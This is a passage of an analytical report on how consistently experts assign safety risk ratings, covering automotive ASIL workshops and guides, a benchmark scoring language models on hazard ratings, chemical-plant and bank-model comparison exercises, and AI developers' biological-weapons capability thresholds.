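All three groups said their discussions had varied with who took part. One group attributed this to differences in experience and training. Another thought experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and wanted to know more about where the pod would operate.

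Two groups felt that the rules had made the process more objective but wanted some of them adjusted. They also asked for more instruction and for worked examples, meaning cases with ratings and the reasons behind them, before using the rules. The third group disagreed, saying that people could interpret the factors and the relationship between them in different ways. Khastgir and colleagues accepted most of this and planned a longer introduction, example cases, fuller descriptions of the hazards and a rule for exposure. The workshop did not test whether examples would have helped, since nobody received any.

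### Whether the rules reduced disagreement

According to the paper's abstract, the approach "demonstrated reduction in variation". Some of the ratings support this. The widest gap in the collision ratings was three classes without the rules and two with them, and in round four all three groups rated the unwanted braking ASIL A. The body of the paper is more cautious and includes the caveat that full agreement might never occur.

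The fairest comparison is between rounds two and three, because the groups were the same and only the rules changed. The gap narrowed from three classes to two on the collision hazard but widened from one to two on the braking hazard. In round two, two of the three groups gave the same ASIL on each hazard. In round three, all three ASILs differed on both hazards, even though two groups agreed on severity each time. Round three may be a harsh test because people need time to learn a new method, but its results don't support the claim.

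The case for the rules therefore rests on round four, which followed a shuffle of the groups. Ratings had also moved closer after the first shuffle, when there were no rules. At each shuffle, people brought the arguments from their old table to the new one, and the moderators remembered what their previous group had decided. By round four, everyone had spent 75 minutes discussing the same two hazards. Ratings would probably converge somewhat under those conditions even without rules. The workshop had no control group that rated the hazards four times without rules, which would have shown how much.

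Luck could also have produced the one full agreement. If three groups each picked at random from three neighbouring classes, all three would match one time in nine. The groups had eight chances to match, two hazards in each of four rounds, and matched once. The experts were not picking at random, but a single match among only three groups is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The groups also disagreed on the ratings behind the matching class. In round four, two groups rated the severity of the unwanted braking S1 and the third rated it S2. The third group must have offset this by rating exposure or controllability one class lower. Before the rules were introduced, all three groups had agreed on severity once for each hazard. The rules covered only severity and controllability, and the three groups never all agreed on either rating while using them. Disagreement about controllability increased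 for both hazards.

Round one is better evidence, but on a different question. It comes close to testing whether people who share a method reach the same ratings. Three groups of experienced people, who had not yet heard one another's views, used the same standard and the same description and disagreed on both hazards. Their disagreement may overstate the problem in industry, where a team has weeks instead of minutes, knows its product well and can look up traffic data.

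### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even complete agreement would not have shown that the ratings were right. Under the severity rule, a pod hitting a stationary pedestrian at 10 km/h is counted as causing no injuries, so the hazard is QM. Three groups applying that rule would all agree on QM, even though an elderly person knocked to the ground at that speed could easily break a hip.

Khastgir and colleagues said they had not focused on whether the rules were valid and left this to later work. They planned to ask experts for feedback and keep adjusting the rules until the groups' ratings fully converged. Convergence is a risky target because a rule that gave every hazard ASIL A would also meet it.

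*A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016), a study from Munich, compared ratings with an answer key instead. Eight master's students with part-time jobs in the car industry each analysed an electronic steering lock alone for 90 minutes, then discussed it in two teams of four. The researchers marked the results against an analysis from an earlier project with Ford, and a senior safety engineer judged any answers that differed from it.

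Discussion improved the students' descriptions of the hazards, from 84.3% correct to 93.7%. Their ratings of severity, exposure and controllability rose from 84.3% to 87.5% correct, which was not a significant difference. The teams discussed only the hazard they considered most serious, and there was again no control group, so the figures are rough. They suggest that discussion helps people agree on what could go wrong more than on how to rate it. These students, too, found the standard's examples insufficient and asked for more.

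An answer key written by experts is still expert opinion, but researchers can also check controllability ratings by putting people in a simulator. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* describes a study that compared the ratings of 15 specialists with the judgements of 49 ordinary participants in seven partly automated driving scenarios. Neither the pod workshop nor the Munich study included such a check.

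### The follow-up workshops

The researchers promised further workshops and held, or at least planned, several. In February 2017 they invited experts to one in Frankfurt, with revised rules and the same four rounds. Automotive IQ's *Workshop Invitation* (2017) describes it as the fourth in a series, after earlier ones in North America and Sweden. The organisers said they would share the results with participants, but none appear to be public. The evidence on the central question, whether better rules bring experts closer together, therefore still comes from twelve people using the first version of the rules.

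The group went on to propose another use for the rules. In *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*, Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017) proposed that an automated vehicle should calculate an ASIL for its current situation while driving, and slow down or limit its functions when the grade is too high. Their sample rule is the workshop's pedestrian table. A vehicle with working sensors can measure its own speed and the pedestrian's, whereas the workshop groups assumed them. Using this table, the vehicle would still rate a 10 km/h collision with a stationary pedestrian as harmless.

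## Published examples and rater training in automotive safety

The experts in the pod workshop asked for worked examples, and some already existed for conventional cars. SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes vehicle standards, published *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (J2980) in 2015 and revised it in 2018 and 2023. J2980 presents a method for determining ASILs and the results for sample hazards. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) publishes VDA 702, which lists driving situations with an exposure class for each.

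### Examples for steering, braking and acceleration

J2980 covers only motion-control systems, which steer, brake or accelerate the car, and only hazards that can lead to a collision. A battery fire or a window that closes on someone's hand is out of scope. SAE International says in the 2023 edition that its committee prioritized motion-control systems because their hazards generally have higher ASILs. The examples are therefore likely to help least with milder hazards, where a team may be deciding between QM and ASIL A. The two earlier editions also covered only passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

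*Application of Functional Safety Standards to the Electrification of a Vehicle Powertrain* (Neblett, 2018) applies the J2980 guide to a student-built hybrid sports car and describes how the guide works. For each function, the team goes through a fixed set of prompts: the function is missing, too strong, too weak, in the wrong direction, active when nobody asked for it, or stuck at one value. In J2980's power steering example, the prompts lead to faults such as a motor that gives no help, or one that pushes left when the driver steers right. Teams that use the same prompts are more likely to start from the same list of faults. In NHTSA's study of lane centering, the analysts marked only one of two nearly identical faults as hazardous.

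The example table has columns for the ratings, the reasons for them and the assumptions behind the analysis. The assumptions column may be the most useful, because the published steering analyses differed mostly as a result of different assumptions about speeds and drivers. Readers can spot such differences quickly if both teams have written their assumptions down.

J2980 gives firms common prompts, a common table and a way to derive severity from the speed and type of a collision, but each team still has to choose the driving situation, the speed and what it expects of the driver. Schranner and colleagues add that speed and collision type are not enough to determine severity objectively.

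### A severity rating worked through

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, followed J2980's guidance on severity for an automatic speed control that stops braking when it shouldn't. In their example, a car travelling at 54 km/h brakes gently to stop 5 metres short of a stationary car. A fault interrupts the braking. The car then brakes as hard as it can, but still hits the stationary car if the interruption was long enough.

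They calculated the impact speed for interruptions of different lengths and used crash statistics to convert each speed into a severity class. The statistics cover people wearing seat belts in the front seats of the striking car.

| Worst severity | Speed at impact | Total length of the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 19 km/h | 1.97 to 2.29 seconds |
| S1 | 19 to 28 km/h | 2.29 to 2.76 seconds |
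| S2 | 28 to 37 km/h | 2.76 to 3.57 seconds |
| S3 | Over 37 km/h | Over 3.57 seconds |

The timing of the fault matters as well as its length. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at about 22 km/h in one simulated approach, but a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds had the same effect. Czarnecki and Kuwajima always assumed the worst timing, so the table shows worst-case rather than typical crash severity.

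Czarnecki and Kuwajima made another cautious assumption in converting speed to injury. The injury statistics depend on how much the crash changes a car's speed, and they set this change equal to the speed at impact. That is nearly true when a car hits a lorry, but when it hits a car of the same mass, the change is only about half the impact speed.

Suppose a second team assumes two cars of equal mass. Even if the first car never brakes and hits the other at 54 km/h, its speed changes by only 27 km/h, which is S1 in the table. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would rate the same crash S3. With the highest exposure and the worst controllability, the second team's rating leads to ASIL B and theirs to ASIL D. Another injury model gives the more cautious rating some independent support, with a 10% chance of serious injury for an impact at about 30 km/h, close to where Czarnecki and Kuwajima's S2 begins.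 But a team that knows which vehicles its customers usually hit could reasonably defend the lower rating.

### The VDA's list of driving situations

The VDA intends its catalogue to be an industry-wide database for exposure ratings. According to VDA (2023), experts assign the classes using several sources of data and consider how long a situation lasts and how often it occurs. The classes are meant for ordinary cars, not taxis or motor homes. Where data exist, firms can look up the basis for a class.

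Two firms that choose the same entry and the same way of measuring exposure will get the same class. As a rule of thumb, the consultancy Kugler Maag recommends measuring exposure by frequency for faults that stay hidden until they matter, such as an airbag that will not inflate, and by duration for faults with an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out at night.

An exposure rating based on duration also depends on how many hours a year the car is driven. Kugler Maag notes that analysts often assume 400 hours for a passenger car but should estimate the figure for each vehicle. A situation that lasts 30 hours a year takes up 7.5% of those 400 hours and is rated E3. In a car driven for 250 hours a year, it takes up 12% and is rated E4.

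A firm must also decide which catalogue entry fits its case. Schranner and colleagues rated a right-angled turn on a slippery street E3, using a much broader entry for all driving on low-friction roads. A car spends only a small part of its time on slippery roads making such turns, so another firm could argue for E2 and get an ASIL one letter lower. E3 is easier to defend because the standard forbids defining situations too narrowly, but firms cannot tell from the catalogue when a situation is too narrow.

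### Why firms can depart from both documents

Neither document is binding. SAE calls J2980 a "Recommended Practice", and the VDA states that its catalogue is incomplete and does not change ISO 26262. Kugler Maag explains that such lists can only give examples because carmakers have a duty to judge their own vehicles and cannot delegate it. A binding list would also make firms use a rating even when it did not suit their car. However, a firm under pressure to save money can also depart from the examples. ISO 26262 provides some protection against this by requiring an independent reviewer to confirm the HARA.

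No one appears to have published a comparison of ratings before and after either document came out. Carmakers could make a rough comparison from their own files. For example, a company that has graded the same steering faults for every new model since 2011, and began using J2980 in 2015, could check whether its teams agreed more afterward. It would have to allow for other changes in those years, including the second edition of ISO 26262 and the engineers' growing experience. A better study would have two groups of teams rate the same hazards and give the examples to only one group.

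### Calibration in the SAFARI benchmark

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent project meant to test AI models, published 3,000 anonymised cases from car industry HARAs. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force, but the driving situation varies. Each case lists the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and distance to other road users, followed by the engineers' description of the danger and their ratings.

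Certified safety engineers originally produced the ratings in company workshops. For the benchmark, Wu and colleagues put their reviewers through a "calibration phase" that covered the definitions of the three ratings, the rules for deriving an ASIL, and difficult cases, including some on controllability. Two engineers then reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the entries. A senior engineer settled the rest.

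That figure is high compared with the pod workshop, where three groups could not agree on either hazard in the first round. But it is weak evidence that calibration helped, because Wu and colleagues had no reviewers who skipped the calibration phase to compare against. The form of the cases may have helped more, since SAFARI's reviewers were given the speeds and distances, while the groups in the pod workshop had to guess them.

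The reviewers were also checking existing ratings, and people tend to leave someone else's answer alone unless it looks clearly wrong. If two reviewers each left 95% of the entries unchanged and chose the other 5% independently, they would agree about 90% of the time, even if neither had thought hard about the entries.

Wu and colleagues report only raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Researchers who study inter-rater reliability usually correct for this. Chance agreement could be high here because most of the cases are QM. If 80% were QM, for example, two people who each guessed QM at random 80% of the time would both answer QM in 64% of cases.

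The 90% figure also combines eight kinds of entry, from descriptions of the hazard to the safety goal. Agreement could be 95% on seven of them and 55% on controllability, and the average would still be 90%. A separate figure for controllability would be especially useful because that was the rating on which the pod groups disagreed more after they received rules.

Wu and colleagues describe the topics covered in the calibration phase but no trial ratings, so the phase may not have been a calibration exercise in the usual sense, in which people rate the same cases, compare their answers and discuss the differences.

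### Language models given three examples

Wu and colleagues used the finished cases to test nine language models. For each new case, they gave a model three similar cases with the engineers' answers and asked it to produce its own analysis. In a second set of runs, they asked the model to write out its reasoning before giving its analysis.

They scored the ratings mainly by macro-F1. The F1 score for each class combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that were correct with the share of the cases belonging to that class that the model found. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare grade such as ASIL C counts as much as QM. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, they also scored a short list of fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

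| Rating | Fixed rules | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, but that score is low. SAFARI contains four grades, QM to C, so a program that always answered QM could score up to almost 0.25, depending on how common QM is. A different model had the highest plain accuracy, 53%. On controllability, the fixed rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

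Writing out their reasoning made the models more likely to make a dangerous error, rating a case as QM when it should have been A, B or C. The share of A, B and C cases rated as QM rose from 14.9% without written reasoning to 41% with it.

Three examples were not enough for these models to reproduce the engineers' ratings, but the test does not show whether the examples helped, because every run included them. Wu and colleagues did not report giving the models ten or a hundred examples, or training them on the 1,600 cases they had set aside for that purpose. Newer models may also do better.

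The examples were also less informative than the worked examples the pod experts wanted. They gave descriptions and ratings, but apparently not the reasons for choosing C1 over C2. An engineer learning a company's practice from colleagues can ask for those reasons, and J2980 includes them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people would learn from J2980.

In some cases the model's answer may have been reasonable. In one case, a car slowing from 40 km/h approaches someone crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability C1, because the driver has time to react, and got ASIL B. The model chose C3 and got ASIL D. At a steady 40 km/h, the car would reach the person in just under three seconds, and one published rule for emergency braking systems, described below, gives C3 for anything under three seconds. A car that is already slowing takes longer, so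 the engineers' rating is probably better. But a company that used the published rule would teach its staff to rate such cases more strictly, and a model that learned from SAFARI would look too lenient by comparison.

### Ratings from crash records and simulation

Other researchers have tried to rely less on judgement by calculating the ratings. Calculation is most useful near the borders between classes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* estimates that moving a borderline case from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, and recommends replacing such classes with estimated ranges and probabilities. Car firms can't do that while ISO 26262 requires an ASIL, but they can use measurements to choose it.

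Severity is the easiest of the three ratings to calculate, because crash records link the forces in a collision to injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calculates it for both real and simulated collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data (2020)* explains that the company estimates the change in each vehicle's speed and the direction of the force, then works out the likely injuries. A collision is S1 if there is at least a 10% chance of a minor injury. None of Waymo's collisions reached S2 or S3. The company found S1 too broad to be informative, so it divided the class by whether an airbag would inflate. Eight collisions, five of them simulated, fell in the more serious group.

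Waymo had a particular collision to measure, but a HARA team must first imagine one. Two HARA teams can therefore use the same statistics and still start from different crashes.

Exposure is harder to calculate because someone has to decide where to collect the data. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a prescribed route, and used simulations for severity and controllability. A route with more motorway or more junctions would have given different exposures, so the method still required judgement, but in choosing the route rather than in assigning the rating.

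In *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) had software assign two of the three hazard ratings. They simulated an emergency braking system in twelve standard test situations, switched it off without warning and assumed that the driver would not brake. The software rated severity by the difference in the two cars' speeds at impact. It rated controllability by the time available before the crash, giving C1 for four seconds or more, C2 for three to four, and C3 for less than three. Sini and Violante set exposure to E4 by hand in every test.

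They adapted their severity limits from the pod workshop's rules, which drew on J2980. The limits are close to those Czarnecki and Kuwajima reached using J2980's guidance.

| Severity | Sini and Violante | Czarnecki and Kuwajima |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Below 21 km/h | Up to 19 km/h |
| S1 | 21 to 26 km/h | 19 to 28 km/h |
| S2 | 26 to 36 km/h | 28 to 37 km/h |
| S3 | 36 km/h and above | Over 37 km/h |

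Both sets of limits give the same severity in all twelve tests. This is weak evidence that J2980 can help separate groups reach more similar severity ratings, at least in the simple case of a rear-end collision. The agreement doesn't show whether the limits are right, since both groups drew on the same guide.

Seven of the twelve tests came out as ASIL B, three as QM, one as ASIL A and one as ASIL D. In the ASIL D test, both cars were travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, when the one in front braked hard. They collided one second later.

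Sini and Violante nevertheless gave the system's safety goal ASIL B. They argued that a driver who follows so closely is misusing the system, and that a warning sound could discourage this. That argument is doubtful because, by their own account, ISO 26262 does not allow the ratings to count protective measures that engineers have yet to add. Under the standard, teams should also consider foreseeable misuse, and Schranner and colleagues quote its example of failing to keep the required distance from the vehicle in front. When a safety goal covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them. A second team with the same simulation results could therefore have assigned ASIL D.

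## Repeated comparison exercises in chemical safety and banking

The car industry's evidence on calibration comes from one small workshop and one set of reviewers with no comparison group. Chemical safety experts and bank supervisors have run larger exercises, in which several teams or firms assess an identical case and compare their answers. In some exercises, they then reassess the case. Like a HARA team, the participants use incomplete data and judgement to produce a figure that determines how much protection someone has to pay for.

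### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams came from organisations with long experience of such work, including the British Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. They could visit the site once, and all received the same documents and the same answers to their questions. Each team used its own methods and data, so the first round tested free-method reliability.

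The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. A large leak could send a toxic cloud over nearby homes. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen and how far the cloud would spread. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

A town planner would have received very different advice depending on the team. One team estimated that a permanent resident's yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 within an average radius of 125 metres around the plant, while another estimated 1,310 metres. If one of the pressurised tanks burst in calm weather, a concentration lethal to 1% of people would extend 570 metres by one estimate and 3,800 metres by another.

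The teams' estimates of accident frequency differed even more. One team expected a certain 10-inch pipe to break about once in 2,500 years, and another expected it once in 50 million years.

The six teams agreed much better on the order of the accidents. Four thought the arm that unloads ships was the most likely part to fail, and all six ranked a burst truck tank at or near the bottom. The seventh team ranked it among the most likely accidents because few failures were needed to cause it. Its method did not consider how unlikely each failure was.

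Agreeing on how risks rank is little help when a grade depends on a fixed limit. Two teams can agree that one accident is more likely than another and still disagree about whether either is too likely to accept.

### Why the estimates differed

Much of the disagreement came from how the teams described the plant. Engineers estimate how often a pipe breaks by multiplying a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length. For the pipeline that feeds the plant, one team counted 10 metres and another 1,000. At a rate of one break a year per 10 million metres of pipe, the shorter length gives one break every million years and the longer gives one every 10,000 years. One team also assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year, while others treated it as always in use.

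Teams also read the same data source differently. Two teams used the same source for the refrigerated tank but chose failure rates that differed by a factor of 50. One described the tank as having a protective outer shell, and the other as having full containment, a safer design.

The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk, ahead of the failure data and the computer models.

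Gaps in knowledge mattered less often, but their effect could be large. When the teams estimated how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank broke and spilled it onto the water, their answers ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of how far a dangerous cloud would reach in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

The teams probably didn't know how uncertain their estimates were. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave an error range for its own result. The ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between those teams' best estimates.

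### What common inputs changed

For a second round, the organisers fixed some of the inputs. Every pipe was now 10 metres long, three of the pipelines were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and ships and trucks unloaded a set number of times. The teams kept their own methods and failure rates. The table gives the ratio of the highest frequency estimate to the lowest in each round.

| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
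|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank bursts | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Common inputs removed most of the disagreement about these two pipes because it had come largely from teams assuming different lengths and hours of use. They made little difference for the unloading arms because the teams had already assumed similar numbers of deliveries. The organisers set no new inputs for the ship's tank, and the spread of estimates for it stayed the same.

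The highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest for four of the eleven accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore understate the spread when they conclude that the estimates now differed by one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold, which the project's report does not explain.

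The second round was also not a full calibration exercise. The teams compared results, discussed the differences, and then reassessed the same accidents. They were not given a new plant to test whether they would now choose similar lengths and definitions without help.

### Banks that assess the same portfolio

Banks must hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their assets. A large bank may estimate that risk with its own models if its supervisor approves them. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so it has a reason to prefer low estimates, much as carmakers do with low ASILs.

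After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, checked how much such estimates differed. For its study of lending, it collected data from more than 100 banks and asked 32 of them about comparable loans to governments, banks and companies. Its report, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), attributes most of the variation between banks to differences in the assets they held. The rest included material differences in how banks and supervisors measured risk.

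These differences in banks' practices could move an outlier's capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. Two banks with the same loans and capital could therefore report ratios of 8% and 12%, although most banks were closer together.

As in ASSURANCE, the participants agreed more on the ranking of risks than on their size. The banks ranked borrowers similarly but gave different estimates of how likely each was to default and how much would be lost if it did. These estimates differed most for loans to governments, which rarely default and so provide little data.

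The Basel Committee also tested the models that banks use for trading. It gave the banks the same invented portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies and other investments, so that differences in their actual holdings could not affect the results. It ran the first exercise in 2012 and a second, with 17 banks, in June 2013. In the second, the simpler of two mixed portfolios would have required €8.6 million of capital at one bank and €18.5 million at another. With more complex investments added, the range widened to between €6.3 million and €19.7 million, according to the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013).

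Part of the difference came from supervisors, who make each bank multiply its model's result by at least 3, and by more if they trust the model less. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* attributes a "sizeable portion" of the variation in the first exercise to supervisors' decisions. The committee therefore also calculated the spread with every multiplier set to 3. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average capital requirement.

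| Mixed portfolio | Actual multipliers | All multipliers set to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 31% | 23% |
| 2013, simpler investments | 24% | 26% |
| 2013, all investments | 26% | 30% |

The second column shows no sign that the banks' models had moved closer together. The apparent progress in the first column came after supervisors narrowed their own range of multipliers from 3–5.5 to 3–4.5. The portfolios and market conditions also changed between the two years, so small differences in the table mean little.

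The committee also used the banks' data to remove some modelling differences. When it applied the same length of price history and the same two calculation rules to every bank, the spread in value-at-risk, a common risk measure, fell by about a third. The remaining two-thirds came from differences in the past profits and losses that the banks had calculated for the portfolios.

### Feedback or new rules

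The two trading exercises come closest to a test of feedback without new limits on models. The committee published the first results in January 2013, and banks reran some of the same portfolios that June. The spread in value-at-risk was generally similar in both exercises, but it grew for shares and commodities, possibly because those markets had become more volatile. Four months is a short time to change a model and get a supervisor's approval, so the test is weak evidence of what feedback can do over several years.

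One newer type of model, which estimates losses from defaults and changes in credit ratings, did become more consistent. The Basel Committee thought this might be because industry practice had matured. But the change could also be due to which models were included, since the 2012 results covered some that banks used only for internal management, while supervisors had approved all the models in 2013.

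The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, has a much longer record of such comparisons. EU law requires banks' models to be compared every year. In its report on lending, the EBA (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, banks' estimates of the chance of default became less spread out for several types of loan. The spread in their estimates of the loss after a default showed no clear trend or fell only slightly.

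These estimates describe each bank's own loans, so some of the spread reflects real differences between those loans. The EBA found that default rates over the previous ten years explained part of the differences in estimated chances of default. It also found that the size of a loan relative to the value of the property securing it explained part of the differences in estimated losses.

Banks' models also came under new rules and closer review in those years. In 2016 the EBA began a programme of common rules for how banks build their models, and the European Central Bank carried out a large review of the models it supervises. The fall in spread may be due to the feedback, the rules, the review, or all three together. The new guidelines covered both estimates, but only one clearly became more consistent, so feedback combined with guidelines does not guarantee agreement. Some banks were still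 changing their models to comply in 2025.

Rules that fix a number have a clearer effect. EU banks using the advanced approach estimate both the chance of default and the loss after it. Those using the simpler foundation approach estimate only the chance of default and largely take the loss from the regulations. The EBA gives the spread for each approach, again expressing the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

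| Type of loan and approach | Chance of default | Loss after default |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, advanced | 40 | 32 |
| Companies, foundation | 94 | 14 |
| Small and medium-sized companies, advanced | 44 | 36 |
| Small and medium-sized companies, foundation | 173 | 19 |

Banks on the foundation approach differed less than other banks on the loss from a default, which the rules largely fix, but more on the chance of default, which they estimate themselves. Since they are evidently not more alike in general, the rules are the most likely reason they agree more closely on losses.

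Exercises on trading risk give similar evidence. EU banks that use their own models now also calculate their capital needs by a standard method, with formulas set by regulators. Results under this method were "significantly more consistent" than those from banks' own models, according to an EBA announcement published by Hungary's central bank, MNB (2025). A year later, the EBA (2026) reported that the average spread in the method's main component had fallen to 8%. Guidance can also make results more consistent without replacing a model. In the same exercise, which covered 43 banks, results for currency investments became more consistent after supervisors issued guidance on them.

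A common minimum needs a shared measurement procedure, because firms can still reach different results if they supply their own inputs. In 2013, the Basel Committee examined a minimum capital charge for certain complex credit investments. The charge was meant to set a floor under the results of banks' own models. The committee had expected those models to vary, but the charge varied more than any of them. Each bank had calculated it from its own estimates of defaults and losses.

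Regulators have since restricted banks' own models further. In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed removing these models for loans to other banks and large companies, and setting minimum values for many of the remaining estimates, according to Management Solutions' *CP on constraints on the use of IRB approaches*. In the EU, lending under the foundation approach grew materially from 2025, when new Basel standards came in, which was too late to explain the trend up to 2024.

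### Agreement without accuracy

*Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviewed the evidence on whether quantitative risk analyses are valid for their stated purposes. Agreement between teams isn't evidence of validity, because a mandatory method can lead them all to the same wrong answer, as the pod workshop's rules could have done.

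The truck's unloading arm shows how this could happen. One team's estimate was hundreds of times higher than any other because the team considered more causes. Besides a mechanical break in the arm, it included the truck moving during unloading, a faulty connection and a defective seal between pipes. Published failure data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues called the estimate "exceptionally pessimistic" and noted that the spread would have been much smaller without it.

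But a driver who pulls away too soon could plausibly cause an accident, even if nobody has good data on it. If regulators had required every team to use only the published rate for mechanical breaks, the teams would have agreed closely but left out the other causes.

A minimum value can have the same effect. Until 2025, EU rules set a floor of 10% on the average loss that banks could assume after a default on home loans. Many banks estimated losses below 10% in their accounts, where no such floor applied. A bank that expected to lose 4% and one that expected to lose 9% would therefore both use 10% when calculating capital. The floor protects against estimates that are too low, but the matching figures are not evidence that either bank's estimate is good. The new EU rules cut the floor to 5%, so the two banks would use 5% and 9% even if neither changed its estimate.

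Complete agreement could even add to the danger. The Basel Committee wants some variety in banks' models because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. Similarly, if every firm classifies hazards using the same flawed method, no firm's result will look unusual enough to reveal the flaw.

### What made an exercise effective

None of these exercises tested its own design, for example by giving feedback to only half the banks. The best-supported feature is identical inputs, which had the largest measured effect in ASSURANCE.

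Organisers also have to check that participants understood the inputs. The Basel Committee asked banks for the starting value of each hypothetical portfolio, which should have been nearly the same at every bank. For each of the seven most specialised portfolios, between two and four of the ten banks gave a value that wrongly included the investments used to offset its risk. Most of these banks had still entered the portfolio correctly, so the committee kept their risk estimates. Without that check, the committee could have mistaken a bank's misreading of the instructions for a difference in its model.

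Someone must also follow up unusual results. After the 2013 trading exercise, international teams of supervisors visited six of the banks to ask about their models. The committee questioned banks about doubtful results and removed any that a bank could neither confirm nor correct. These checks make the data more reliable, but they can also reduce the spread of results without banks changing how they measure risk. In the EBA's latest exercise, supervisors judged most of the deviations in banks' own trading models to be justified, and flagged seven banks for further review under the standard method. A supervisor can require a bank to explain or change its model, whereas the organisers of ASSURANCE could only request explanations or changes.

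Publishing the spread of results shows firms and outsiders how large the problem is, and organisers can do it without revealing who produced each result. ASSURANCE identified its teams only by number and kept their full reports private. The Basel Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said in 2013 that supervisors and banks were using information about each bank's relative position to improve consistency. Car firms that keep their hazard analyses secret could take part on similar terms if they trusted the organiser.

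Repeating a comparison exercise can show change only if some of the cases stay the same. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covered loans to individuals and small businesses at 35 banks. It extended the 2013 study of loans to governments, banks and companies, but could not show whether banks now agreed more about those loans.

Participants who see the same cases every year may also get better at the exercise rather than at measuring risk. The law firm A&O Shearman reported that the spread in the EBA's 2024 trading exercise had fallen because banks submitted better data, which it attributed to improved instructions, banks' knowledge of the portfolio and the correction of earlier problems. All of these could happen without a bank changing its model. In 2013 the Basel Committee combined repeated portfolios with new ones, which is a partial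 safeguard because banks that had only learned the old cases would still disagree on the new ones.

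## How AI developers read the biological weapons threshold

The banks in those exercises estimated the same quantities, whereas each AI developer wrote the threshold it applies. For biological weapons, though, the wordings look close. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025. The Forum found "slight variations on the same core" idea, which is that a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

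| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with | Amount of help | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research and tools | "Material" | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | What was online in 2023 | "Significant" | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon |
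| Google | People with few resources | None given | "Significant" | Cause mass casualties much more easily |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other tools now available | Enough to succeed | Consistently carry out complex laboratory work |
| Microsoft (Critical) | People with low skill | None given | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Develop and deliver a known weapon |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" | Create a known threat |

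Microsoft also had two lower levels, while Anthropic and OpenAI each had a higher one for more advanced weapons work.

### Skill, reliability and the amount of help

OpenAI is concerned about people it calls novices, though they have some technical training. Anthropic is also concerned about people with basic scientific training. Amazon's wording could cover a professional chemist who has never grown a virus. Google classified people by resources instead of skill, so a trained biologist with little money fits its description better than a wealthy beginner.

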